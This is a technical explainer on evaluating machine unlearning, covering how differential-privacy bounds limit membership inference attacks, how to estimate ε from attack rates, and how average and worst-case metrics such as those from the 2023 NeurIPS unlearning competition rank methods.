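Differential privacy does not permit the smaller amount of noise in general, because that amount would depend on the data and could reveal which dataset the company had used. Unlearning compares two outcomes with the same retained customers, so the amount of noise is the same in both and does not reveal which one occurred. Heinzler and colleagues prove that the smaller amount is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning. Their guarantee is still a worst case, but only over the records that people might have asked the company to delete.

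*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) narrows the guarantee further by letting the noise and the certificate depend on each deletion request. Deleting an ordinary record then needs less noise than deleting an extreme one. Heinzler and colleagues regard the standard guarantee, which uses one ε for all permitted requests, as stronger.

### From the definition to a limit on attacks

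Suppose that an attacker receives either an unlearned model or a retrained one and has to say which it is. Let S be the set of models to which the attacker answers "unlearned". The probability that an unlearned model falls into S is the attack's TPR, and the probability that a retrained model does is its FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The mirror image comes from the models outside S, to which the attacker answers "never seen". A retrained model lands there with probability 1 − FPR and an unlearned one with probability 1 − TPR, so

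1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

The TPR inequality limits how reliably an attacker can identify forgotten examples, and the symmetric inequality limits how reliably an attacker can rule them out. The same derivation works for ordinary membership inference on a differentially private model, with "member" in place of "unlearned". *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the steps in terms of false alarms and missed detections.

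Because S can be any set of models, the inequalities hold even for attackers with unlimited computing power who can inspect every parameter. An attack that uses less information, such as U-LiRA with its single logit, cannot do better. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves the converse, so a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every decision rule.

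A cap on accuracy follows from the two inequalities. With δ = 0 they can be rearranged as

e^ε · FPR + (1 − TPR) ≥ 1

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε) · (FPR + 1 − TPR) ≥ 2. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus half the sum of the two error rates, FPR and 1 − TPR, so

balanced accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The table shows what each limit allows when δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
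|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 14.8% | 99.3% |

At ε = 5, the cap on accuracy excludes almost no attacks, but the limit on the TPR still prevents an attacker from identifying more than about one in seven members at an FPR of 0.1%. Conversely, an attack with a TPR of 3% at that FPR rules out ε = 3, even if its accuracy is barely above 50%.

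Neither limit can be tightened in general. For example, a system could publish only whether Anna's record was in the training data, and give the wrong answer 26.9% of the time. This satisfies differential privacy for Anna with ε = 1, because a "yes" is 2.7 times as likely if her record was there as if it wasn't. An attacker who believes every answer has an accuracy of 73.1% and an FPR of 26.9%. To reduce the FPR to 0.1%, the attacker has to ignore a random selection of nearly all the "yes" answers, which leaves a TPR of 0.27%. The 73.1% accuracy and 0.27% TPR match the table.

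The earlier paper *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang et al., 2020) describes a looser bound of e^ε − 1 on the difference between TPR and FPR. This bound exceeds 100%, and so excludes nothing, once ε is above 0.69. At ε = 1, the table's accuracy column implies a difference of at most 46.2 percentage points.

The fraction e^ε / (1 + e^ε) also limits how sure an attacker can become about any one person. If δ = 0 and the odds of membership are even beforehand, no output can raise them above e^ε to 1, which is a probability of 73.1% at ε = 1. Guessing only when most confident doesn't help the attacker exceed this limit. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) describes audits that rely on this fact. The auditor may abstain on doubtful examples, and if the remaining guesses are correct more often than the limit and chance together allow, the claimed ε is wrong.

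The protection a given ε provides depends partly on how rare members are. Assuming even odds sets the starting probability of membership too high when members are rare, as in Jayaraman and colleagues' example of epidemic patients in a city. If 1% of the people an attacker considers are members, ε = 1 keeps the probability of membership below 2.7% for everyone, whatever the model outputs. With ε = 5, it can reach 60%.

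### Reading ε off an attack

The inequalities also work in reverse. If an attack achieves certain rates, any ε that would forbid them is too small:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

ε ≥ ln( (1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR) )

The larger result is the stronger evidence. The competition's estimates use this formula. An evaluator who knows only the balanced accuracy can instead invert the accuracy cap, which gives ε ≥ ln( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ) when δ = 0.

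Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, report both kinds of figure for an attack on a method that combines gradient ascent with further training. On examples they had selected as vulnerable, the attack had an accuracy of 68.5% and a TPR of 22.75% at an FPR of 1%. With δ = 0, the accuracy implies

ε ≥ ln(0.685 / 0.315) = 0.78

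and the tail implies

ε ≥ ln(0.2275 / 0.01) = 3.12

The method does not satisfy ε = 0.78, because that value allows a TPR of at most about 2.2% at an FPR of 1%, and the attack reached ten times as much. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy could miss this, since accuracy counts errors without distinguishing which group they are in. An attack that misclassified 31.5% of each group would also have an accuracy of 68.5%, but its results would be consistent with ε = 0.78.

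The tail doesn't always give a higher lower bound on ε than accuracy does. The LOSS attack's accuracy of 60% implies an ε of at least 0.41, while its TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1% implies nothing about ε. The mirror-image inequality would capture the attack's ability to recognise non-members. At any one threshold, the larger of the two logarithms is at least as high as the bound from accuracy, because the accuracy cap follows from the same two inequalities. An evaluator who has the whole ROC curve therefore never needs accuracy to bound ε.

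Both 0.78 and 3.12 are point estimates, which treat the measured rates as exact. The tail estimate, 3.12, is less reliable because a 1% FPR may be based on only a few false positives. If the true FPR were 2%, the same TPR would imply an ε of only 2.43. A defensible lower bound on ε needs confidence intervals for the TPR and FPR.

An evaluator must halve these estimates before comparing them with an unlearning guarantee. In the attack by Naderloui and colleagues, as in the unlearning game described earlier, the attacker always faces an unlearned model and must decide whether the developer removed this example along with others, or only the others. (ε, 0)-unlearning puts each of these models within a factor of e^ε of the same retrained model, so they can differ from each other by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore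 halve the value that their attacks yield. Halving the two estimates here gives 0.39 and 1.56, so the attack would refute a claim of ε = 1 relative to retraining only if the evaluator looked at the tail.

The conversion gets worse when δ is above zero. Heinzler and colleagues note that the allowance between two unlearned models then rises to (1 + e^ε) · δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues restrict their main analysis to δ = 0 because this larger allowance can make the result useless.

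### Why pooled rates can refute a guarantee but not establish one

The inequalities apply to one person at a time, whereas most evaluations report one TPR and one FPR for a whole group. Suppose that the guarantee holds for each of n people:

TPR_i ≤ e^ε · FPR_i + δ for every person i

Averaging both sides over the n people gives the same inequality for the average rates. If the average rates violate it, at least one person's rates must violate it too, so the evaluator can conclude that the guarantee is false without knowing whose rates they are.

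A pooled attack result within the limit does not show that the guarantee holds. Attack A in the previous section, which exposed one person in 1,000, had a pooled TPR of about 0.2% at an FPR of 0.1%. That implies an ε of only ln 2, or 0.69, which is compatible with a guarantee of ε = 1. Yet the exposed person has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, which is impossible under any finite ε unless δ is 1. The pooled result stays within the limit because the attack guesses randomly on the other 999 people.

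In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Aerni and colleagues, the pooled TPR was about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, which corresponds to an ε of at least 3.7. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9% at the same FPR, which corresponds to an ε of at least 6.9. Both ε values are point estimates for ordinary training without unlearning. The pooled result suggests that the attacker's evidence can multiply the odds of membership by 40, and the result for the single image shows that it can multiply them by about 1,000.

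A pooled violation counts only if the two rates average over the same people, or over groups that differ only by chance. Flipping a coin to decide whether each example goes into the forget set or stays out of training produces such groups. Without this randomization, an attacker might separate the groups without using the model. For example, if the forget set contained every picture of a ship and the unseen examples were pictures of other things, an attacker could separate them by looking at the pictures. Naderloui and colleagues exclude the removal of entire classes because such "blind" attacks would beat any attack on the model. An ε computed from them would reflect how the evaluator chose the examples rather than leakage.

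Pooling over datasets raises the same difficulty. A violation on one dataset and one forget set refutes a guarantee for all datasets and forget sets. The competition's estimates could therefore show that such a guarantee is false, but a low estimate would provide no information about other forget sets.

### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from proofs

An attack gives only a lower bound on ε, because a better attack may always exist. A proof gives an upper bound that holds for every attack. If the proof gives ε ≤ 8 and the best known attack gives ε ≥ 2, the true value is between 2 and 8.

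The lower bound from an attack can fall well below the proven upper bound because the attack is weak or because the proof allows for more leakage than the method ever produces. A proof of differential privacy also covers the most damaging dataset and an attacker who sees everything the procedure releases, while an evaluator usually attacks a natural dataset through the model's outputs. Liu and Xiong call an audit tight when its lower bound comes close to the proven upper bound. The developer can then conclude that the analysis leaves little room for improvement.

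When the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, something is wrong with the guarantee. Liu and Xiong point out that differentially private training depends on correct code, and that developers may add too little noise or fail to limit each example's influence on an update. An attack can reveal such errors without anyone reading the code. Sarmasarkar and colleagues apply the same logic to unlearning. Their auditor tests the claim that a method's ε is below a certain value. If the test does not reject the claim, the guarantee has passed the test but has not been proved.

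Heuristic unlearning has no proven upper bound on ε to compare with the lower bound from an attack. An attack that does no better than chance gives only ε ≥ 0, which holds by definition. Hayes and colleagues suggest that researchers derive formal bounds on how well attacks against unlearned models can do.

The unlearning literature often words this differently. Grimes and colleagues recommend strong attacks as a way to obtain "a high-quality upper-bound on privacy". Privacy here is the opposite of leakage, so an upper bound on privacy is a lower bound on leakage. If an attacker can identify 20% of the forgotten examples, the model leaks at least that much, and a better attacker might show that it leaks more. The same paper describes differential privacy as a proven upper bound on leakage. A reader who confuses the two bounds could mistake a failed attack for a guarantee.

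*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses a third phrase, "a conservative upper bound on privacy risk", for the results of attacks on deliberately overfitted models. These models did up to 30 percentage points worse on new data than on their training data, which makes membership easy to detect. The reasoning is that a method that hides membership in these models should do at least as well on a model that memorises less. However, a stronger attack on the same models could find more leakage, and the test does not limit how much, so although it may be a sensible stress test, it does not give an upper bound in the mathematical sense.

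### What differential privacy offers a forget set

A model trained with differential privacy already provides some unlearning. Differential privacy guarantees that the model's distribution would have been nearly the same if any one person's record had been missing. When that person asks for deletion, the developer can leave the model unchanged and still satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning with the same ε and δ. Heinzler and colleagues call this passive unlearning. It also prevents anyone from comparing versions from before and after the deletion, because the developer never publishes a second model.

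Larger forget sets weaken the guarantee. To compare the model with one trained without k people, imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of e^ε, so k removals can change it by e^kε. The allowances also accumulate, and each earlier one grows by a factor of e^ε at every further step. The total is

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(k−1)ε)

This result is called group privacy. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) gives a slightly looser form, in which ε becomes kε and δ becomes k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. The next table uses the exact sum and starts from a strong guarantee for one person, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001.

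| People in the forget set | ε for the group | δ for the group | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000016 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0014 | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | almost 100% |

For a group of 100 people, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker who can tell almost perfectly whether the model trained on their data. Such an attacker may not exist, because group privacy gives only an upper bound on an attacker's success.

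The weaker guarantee applies to the group as a whole. An attacker who asks only whether Anna's record was in the training data is comparing two datasets that differ in one record, so the original ε of 0.1 still applies to her, however many others have asked for deletion. The larger value matters when the group shares the fact to be hidden, such as whether a model was trained on a particular clinic's records. It also matters when the standard is closeness to a model retrained without all 100 people, as (ε, δ)-unlearning requires.

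Grimes and colleagues consider group-level differential privacy a sensible basis for unlearning tests because developers are likely to process deletion requests in batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues argue that certified unlearning, which covers arbitrary sets of deletions, is closer to group privacy than to the usual guarantee for one record. They test batches of examples because an audit designed for single records gives only a loose bound on the ε of a whole forget set.

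A developer who wants to protect groups from the start has to add more noise. Huang and Canonne use a version of differential privacy that measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ, which grows to k²ρ for a group of k people. For Gaussian noise, ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so giving the group the same protection as one person requires a standard deviation k times as large.

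Huang and Canonne also work out how many deletions a model can absorb before this noise ruins it. They assume a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, and an algorithm that stores nothing about the training data except the model. The number of deletions is then at most on the order of

n · ε · α / √(d · ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and α the extra error that the developer will accept. Doubling the training data doubles the number of deletions, while a model with four times as many parameters can absorb only half as many. The limit is tight, so no cleverer algorithm of this kind could do better by more than a constant factor. An algorithm that keeps additional information about the training data can handle more deletions, but the stored information then becomes something that an attacker could steal.

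## The case for average measures, and whether they rank methods correctly

Heuristic unlearning comes with no such limits, so a developer has to choose between methods by testing them. An average may be good enough for that choice. If one method leaks less than another both on average and about its worst-protected people, the developer can pick the right method using an average that takes little compute, even if it understates how much both methods leak. Averages also have uses that have little to do with individual privacy.

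### Where an average is the better measure

The simplest attacks need one unlearned model and some examples to run it on, while most per-example attacks need shadow models. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) timed both on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. Running a model over the data took about 45 seconds, and computing a simple score from its outputs took about 0.2 seconds more. Training one shadow model took 41 minutes, and evaluators usually train many.

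Average measures also vary less by chance. With 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen examples, a balanced accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With the same examples, the threshold for the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% depends on the one or two highest-scoring unseen examples, so a different sample of unseen examples could change the TPR severalfold.

An average can be the right measure, in principle, for someone who wants to remove a whole collection. Suppose a publisher withdraws 1,000 articles from a training set, and an attack labels 55% of forgotten articles and 45% of unseen ones "unlearned". For any single article, that label raises the probability only from 50% to 55%. Over the whole collection, the publisher would expect about 550 such labels if the model had once trained on the articles and about 450 if it had not. If the errors are independent, chance would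 typically move either count by only about 16, so the publisher could be almost certain which was true. A test that looked only for single articles an attacker could identify with confidence might find nothing.

Some developers use unlearning for reasons other than privacy, such as undoing the effect of mislabelled or manipulated training data or removing outdated data, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out in their report on the 2023 competition. A developer who removes mislabelled photographs wants the model to make fewer mistakes, and the error rate over all the affected images measures that directly. The competition's organisers accept that simpler measures than their own may be enough for some of these purposes.

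In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose the metric according to how harmful each kind of error is. They use balanced accuracy when a false alarm and a missed member are about equally harmful. For a copyright owner who searches a model for infringed works, a miss is worse, so they fix the false-negative rate (the share of members the attack misses) at a low value such as 0.1% and report how many non-members the attack can still rule out. For privacy audits, their main standard is the TPR at a low FPR.

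### What papers report in 2026

Two years after Grimes and colleagues criticised the reliance on accuracy and recall, Chen and colleagues describe much the same practice. They report that most unlearning researchers train an attack to separate retained from unseen examples on the retrained model, then apply it to the unlearned model. These researchers treat a smaller difference in the attack's accuracy between the two models as a sign of better unlearning. Chen and colleagues also use this difference to compare unlearning methods, although they report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for ordinary models.

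In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) propose a method that makes larger changes in the more stable layers of a network. They measure membership leakage by the attack's AUC, with 0.5 as the ideal. Sun and colleagues compare their own test with seven others by the share of the forget set that looks like non-members under each test. For an attack, this share is the complement of recall and has the same weakness.

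The choice of metric also affects which attack looks strongest. Chen and colleagues ran two recent attacks on a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Quantile MIA, which predicts what score would be normal for each example if the model had never seen it, had an accuracy of 80.5% but identified only 0.24% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. RMIA, which uses shadow models and compares each example with others, had a lower accuracy of 75.3% but identified 9.44% of members at the same FPR. An evaluator who chose by accuracy would pick Quantile MIA, although it identified about a fortieth as many members at that FPR.

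### Newer tests that pool the forget set

A more basic fault of attack accuracy and AUC is that they don't always give the retrained model the best score. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) shows this with models trained under very weak differential privacy. The attack's AUC was 0.521 on retrained models and 0.512 on models unlearned with SalUn, a heuristic method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. By this measure, SalUn did better than retraining, the standard it is meant to match.

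They propose the SWAP test as a remedy, in a paper that the machine learning conference NeurIPS published in 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. Suppose that an attack answers "unlearned" for every dark photograph, whatever the model does. If 60% of the forget set and 40% of the unseen set happen to be dark, the attack has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% even on a retrained model. The evaluator therefore repeats the whole experiment with the two sets exchanged, so that the model trains on the formerly unseen photographs and then unlearns them. The attack now has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 60%. Writing A₁ and A₂ for the difference between TPR and FPR in the two runs, the evaluator computes

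unlearning quality = 1 − |A₁ + A₂| / 2

For the retrained model, the two differences are +20 and −20 percentage points, so they cancel and the quality is 1. If a model leaks, the attack recognises forgotten examples in both runs and the differences add up. Tu and colleagues prove that the differences cancel for any attack on retrained models, provided the two runs swap the same two sets. With two random splits that partly overlap, an attacker can reach the maximum difference even against a retrained model.

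The SWAP test takes the strongest of several attacks but averages over examples. Attack A from the earlier example, which exposes one person in 1,000 and guesses at random about everyone else, has a TPR only 0.1 percentage points above its FPR, so the unlearning quality would be 0.999. Retrained models, which leak nothing about the forgotten examples, scored between 0.993 and 0.998 in the experiments, so nobody could tell from the score that anyone was exposed.

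At the other end of the scale, models that had not unlearned anything still scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks. They used four older attacks, none of which builds a separate rule for each example.

They also prove that a method with (ε, δ)-unlearning has a quality of at least 4(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1. With δ = 0, this minimum is about 0.08 at ε = 1 and reaches zero at about ε = 1.1. They tested the prediction on models trained with ε values of 50, 150 and 600. Quality fell as ε rose, as expected, but the bound gives no useful minimum for ε values that large.

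The underlying game lets the evaluator choose how often to draw each example based on its sensitivity, so someone worried about the worst-protected people could put most of the weight on those people's examples. It also lets the attacker see many examples from the same set before answering, which would suit the publisher with 1,000 articles. The experiments, however, weighted every example equally and showed the attacker one at a time.

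Sun and colleagues argue that a failed attack does not prove that a model has forgotten, because forgotten examples may resemble neither members nor non-members. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), therefore uses the model's features, the numbers it computes internally for each example, instead of attacks on individual examples. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture, with a share ρ from the non-member distribution and the rest from the member distribution, and finds the ρ that fits best.

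For example, if a single feature averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.2 for the forget set, then ρ is (10 − 5.2) / (10 − 4), or 80%. SMI uses many features and matches how they vary together, and a variant called SMI-M compares the distributions more flexibly. Neither needs shadow models. Sun and colleagues also repeated the calculation on random resamples of the forget set to give a range for ρ, and found that the estimate stabilized at about 200 examples.

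The average of 5.2 could mean that every forgotten example has moved most of the way towards the non-members, or that a fifth of them have not moved at all. SMI uses more information than the average, but it still reports one ρ for the whole forget set. In a set of 1,000 people, one person who remains fully exposed changes ρ by a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture also cannot represent over-unlearned examples. If gradient ascent has pushed an example well past the non-members, SMI still treats it as part member and part non-member.

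The scale is also inaccurate at the top. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so its ρ should be 100%, but SMI-M gave values between about 90% and 94%. If unlearning had no effect for 60 to 100 people in 1,000, ρ would fall by the same amount. A developer who got a ρ of 92% would have to compare it with a retrained model's ρ to know whether it was good.

In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately test whether the removed subset as a whole still carries a detectable trace, rather than testing individual examples. They argue that most unlearning algorithms remove a random 5% to 20% of the training data, and that the signal from any one example is weak after unlearning. Their test relies on the idea that examples used in the same training run all shape the same parameters, which makes the model's responses to them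 statistically dependent on one another.

The evaluator splits a subset of the forget set into two random halves and measures the dependence between the model's internal responses to the two halves. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The evaluator does the same for a subset of retained examples and a subset of unseen ones. Unlearning passes if the forget set's distribution is closer to the unseen subset's than to the retained subset's.

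Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained models, where they knew which subsets the model had trained on. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On CIFAR-100, F1 was at least 0.97 with subsets of 400 examples. With a smaller network and photographs of house numbers, F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 with 400 examples and from 0.73 to 0.90 with 2,000. The test could therefore help a publisher with a large collection, but a person with one record in the training data would learn nothing from it.

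### How the competition scored forgetting

The 2023 NeurIPS competition tried to combine strong per-example attacks with a single score for ranking. Its 1,121 teams had to make the age predictor forget in about a fifth of the time retraining would take, without seeing the data or the details of the attacks. Triantafillou and colleagues computed the score as follows.

1. They trained 512 models without the forget set and ran the team's algorithm 512 times to get as many unlearned models.
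2. For one forgotten photograph, they recorded the logit of each model's confidence in the correct age group, which gave 512 numbers for each kind of model.
3. They tried many rules for telling the two sets of numbers apart. Some rules used one cut-off. Others used two, with the narrower distribution between them, because some algorithms produced distributions that one cut-off could not separate.
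4. They converted each rule's error rates into ε and kept the largest value, which belongs to the strongest attack on that photograph.
5. They sorted the ε values into bins 0.5 wide and gave each photograph points according to its bin, with half as many points for each higher bin.
6. They averaged the points over the forget set to get the forgetting score F.

The organisers multiplied F by two ratios to get the final score. These compared the unlearned model's accuracy with that of the retrained models, one on retained photographs and the other on new ones. Because the attack compares unlearned models directly with retrained ones, its ε values don't need to be halved, as those from the usual unlearning game do. If a rule made no errors, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of its two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule, assuming that a larger sample would have contained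 some errors of that type.

The points follow from the formula 2 / 2ⁿ, where n is the bin number, equal to ε / 0.5 rounded down.

| ε for one photograph | Bin number n | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to just under 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to just under 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 to just under 3.5 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Infinite (no errors) | none | 0 |

The table numbers the bins from 0, as the formula implies. The competition report's text numbers them from 1, which would halve every score but leave all comparisons unchanged.

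Consider two methods and a forget set of 1,000 people with one photograph each. The first method leaves everyone at ε = 1, so each person earns 0.5 points and F is 0.5. The second leaves 250 people near ε = 0, who earn 2 points each, and completely exposes the other 750, who earn none. Its F is 250 × 2 / 1,000, which is also 0.5. If the second method protected 300 people and exposed 700, its F would rise to 0.6 and it would rank above the first method, which completely exposes nobody.

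In this case even average accuracy is a better guide. With δ = 0, an attacker facing the first method can be right at most 73.1% of the time. Against the second, the attacker is right about all of the 750 exposed people and half of the rest, or 87.5% overall. The methods tie in F because a person at ε = 1 can lose only half a point, however exposed they become, but can gain one and a half points if their ε falls close to zero. F uses the strongest attack on each person, but because it averages the points, it can still fail to show that most people have no protection.

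The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead. They worried that it would be too pessimistic, and found that it hardly distinguished the algorithms, because many were similarly bad in the worst case and differed only in how they treated everyone else. This is a serious point in favour of averages, since a metric on which every method scores equally badly doesn't help in choosing one. But an evaluator who has an ε for every person could use a tail metric other than the maximum, such as the share of people whose ε is above a chosen value. A value of 3 would separate the two methods in the example.

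### Whether the order survives a change of measure

Some evidence suggests that an attack needing little compute is enough to rank unlearning methods. Hayes and colleagues found that weak and strong attacks put the methods in a similar order, although the weak attacks made all of them look safer. If that holds generally, a developer could choose a method using a weak attack and run a strong one, which takes more compute, only to measure how much the chosen method leaks.

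The competition's ranking was also stable under most changes to how the organisers computed F. After the competition, they recalculated the scores with fresh models for every estimate, with reused models, and with random resamples from a smaller pool. They also chose the attack's cut-offs on one set of models and measured its errors on another. The order of the leading methods stayed the same each time.

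The exception was the version that needed the least compute, which the competition had used. It started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated an entry called Fanchuan. The organisers suspect this happened because Fanchuan adds no noise of its own, so its results depend more on the starting model.

Tu and colleagues likewise report that the SWAP test ranked methods consistently across dataset sizes, forget-set sizes, network architectures and three image datasets. Sun and colleagues compared three heuristic methods in eight settings, and SMI-M ranked SCRUB first in seven.

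Except for the one by Hayes and colleagues, these results show that a single measure stays consistent when the data or sampling changes. A developer who uses an average to find the method with the least worst-case leakage needs different measures to be consistent with each other, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The competition's organisers compared F with the "accuracy gap", which they describe as arguably the most common measure in the literature. It is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Both measures identified the weakest method, which only continued training on the retain set. It classified 93.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly, against 85.6% for retrained models, and had the lowest F. The two measures often ranked the other methods differently, and several methods with similar gaps had very different values of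 F.

Average measures can hide differences between models because errors on different people can cancel out. Suppose retrained models all misclassify the same 144 of 1,000 forgotten photographs, and an unlearned model misclassifies 144 others. The accuracy gap is zero, but the unlearned model differs from the retrained models on 288 photographs, and an attacker could use any of them.

The organisers also tried a simple population attack based on the model's losses. It too rated the leading entries above the weakest method, but it ordered them differently from F and did not reproduce the clear lead that an entry called Sebastian had under F. The confidence intervals were so wide that the organisers draw no firm conclusion from this.

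Two average measures can disagree even more sharply. In Tu and colleagues' experiments without differential privacy, the SWAP test rated selective synaptic dampening (SSD) well above the other heuristic methods, but SSD ranked last by AUC. The attack's AUC was 0.756 after SSD and 0.62 on models that had not unlearned anything, so by that measure SSD was worse than no unlearning.

The ranking of methods can depend on the attack as well as the metric. Chen and colleagues compared SalUn with another heuristic method, SFR-on, by how far an attack's accuracy on each unlearned model differed from its accuracy on the retrained model. Under the stronger attacks, SFR-on was generally closer to the retrained model when the developer removed one class or a random 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn was closer when the developer removed half. The order changed under some of the other attacks. This conflicts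 with Hayes and colleagues' finding that the order is similar across attacks, though a comparison of only two methods cannot show how often rankings change. The scores were also all averages, so they do not show which method better protects its most exposed people.

Rankings may not hold on new data either. The competition's organisers tried the methods on images of handwritten characters, with little or no tuning. Sebastian remained among the best, but some of the other leading entries did worse than methods from the literature, and the organisers found no settings that worked for Fanchuan. More tuning might have changed the order again. The entrants had also worked to improve their scores on this measure during the competition, while the older methods may have been designed for other goals.

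The competition's ε values for individual photographs are the closest thing to a comparison between average and tail rankings. Before the adjustment for accuracy, Sebastian had the highest F and an entry called Forget came second. Unlike the other leading methods, Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4, so a developer who cared most about the worst-protected people might prefer it to the method with the best average. The photographs that were hardest to forget also differed between the two methods, so choosing between them partly decides who stays exposed. The choice made almost no difference for a few people, whose photographs had an ε close to 6, about the highest value the test could measure, under all twelve methods that the organisers compared.

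## The case that worst-case attacks overstate the practical risk

The competition's organisers could measure an ε close to 6 because they had trained 512 models of each kind with their own code and data. An outsider who wants to know whether a neighbour asked for their data to be deleted has one model and perhaps a rough idea of how the developer trained it. Some researchers therefore argue that strong attacks, and the tail metrics used with them, describe a danger that few people face.

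### What a strong attack takes for granted

A LiRA-type attacker has to know the model's architecture and training procedure, or guess them well. The attacker also needs the target's full record to query the model with, and plenty of other data from the same distribution as the training set. The attacker must then train shadow models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues spent about 29 hours training 256 of them for CIFAR-10, while the model under attack takes seven minutes to train.

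Evaluators usually give the attacker two further advantages. They choose the candidates so that half are members, and they set the attack's threshold using the target model's scores on examples whose membership they already know, which is the information a real attacker would be trying to learn.

An evaluator who works for the developer has all of these things, so the assumptions are reasonable for measuring how much a model could leak, but less so for predicting what an outsider would achieve.

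### How base rates change the meaning of a guess

The assumption about numbers matters most when an attacker wants to act on a result. Precision is the share of "member" guesses that are correct. If π is the share of candidates who really are members, then

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

Take an attack with a TPR of 8.53% at an FPR of 1%, and 100,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
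|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,265 | 500 | 89.5% |
| 10% | 853 | 900 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 85 | 990 | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.8% |

The attack is equally good in every row. It multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, or 8.53, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8.53 to 99.

A low base rate of members affects tail metrics as well as accuracy. If 1% of candidates are members, an attack needs a TPR/FPR ratio of at least 1,881 to reach 95% precision. No attack can reach that ratio at an FPR of 0.1%, because even a TPR of 100% gives a ratio of only 1,000.

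For unlearning, the base rate depends on whom the attacker is looking for and which group they are searching. Usually only a small share of the people in a training set ask for deletion, so an attacker searching a whole city for them starts from even lower odds than one searching for ordinary members. The odds are much higher if the attacker has a short list of customers who left after a scandal.

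### LiRA against models trained to generalise

In their 2026 study, Jebreel and colleagues removed several of the attacker's usual advantages at once. The attacker could still train 256 shadow models with roughly the right architecture on data from the right distribution, but had to choose thresholds from those models alone. The study also assumed that the developer tries to prevent overfitting so that the model works well on new data.

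They trained models in three ways. The baseline copied the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard measures against overfitting: more random distortion of the training images, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third combined these measures with transfer learning, in which the developer starts from a network trained on a large general dataset and only fine-tunes it. Each of the 256 models was used in turn as the target, with the others as its shadow models.

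The baseline CIFAR-10 models' average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, and LiRA exploits that difference in confidence. The models don't look badly overfitted by accuracy, which was 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on new ones. The table gives the results of the standard online attack on CIFAR-10.

| | Baseline | Measures against overfitting | Those measures and transfer learning |
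|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Loss on new images / loss on training images | 71 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.52% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.001% | 4.0% | 0.25% | 0.065% |
| Precision if 10% are members | 99.5% | 90.9% | 70.8% |
| Precision if 1% are members | 94.7% | 66.5% | 49.1% |

The TPRs come from thresholds set on the target model, so they fall only because of the better training. Accuracy on new images also went up, so developers did not have to give up accuracy for this protection.

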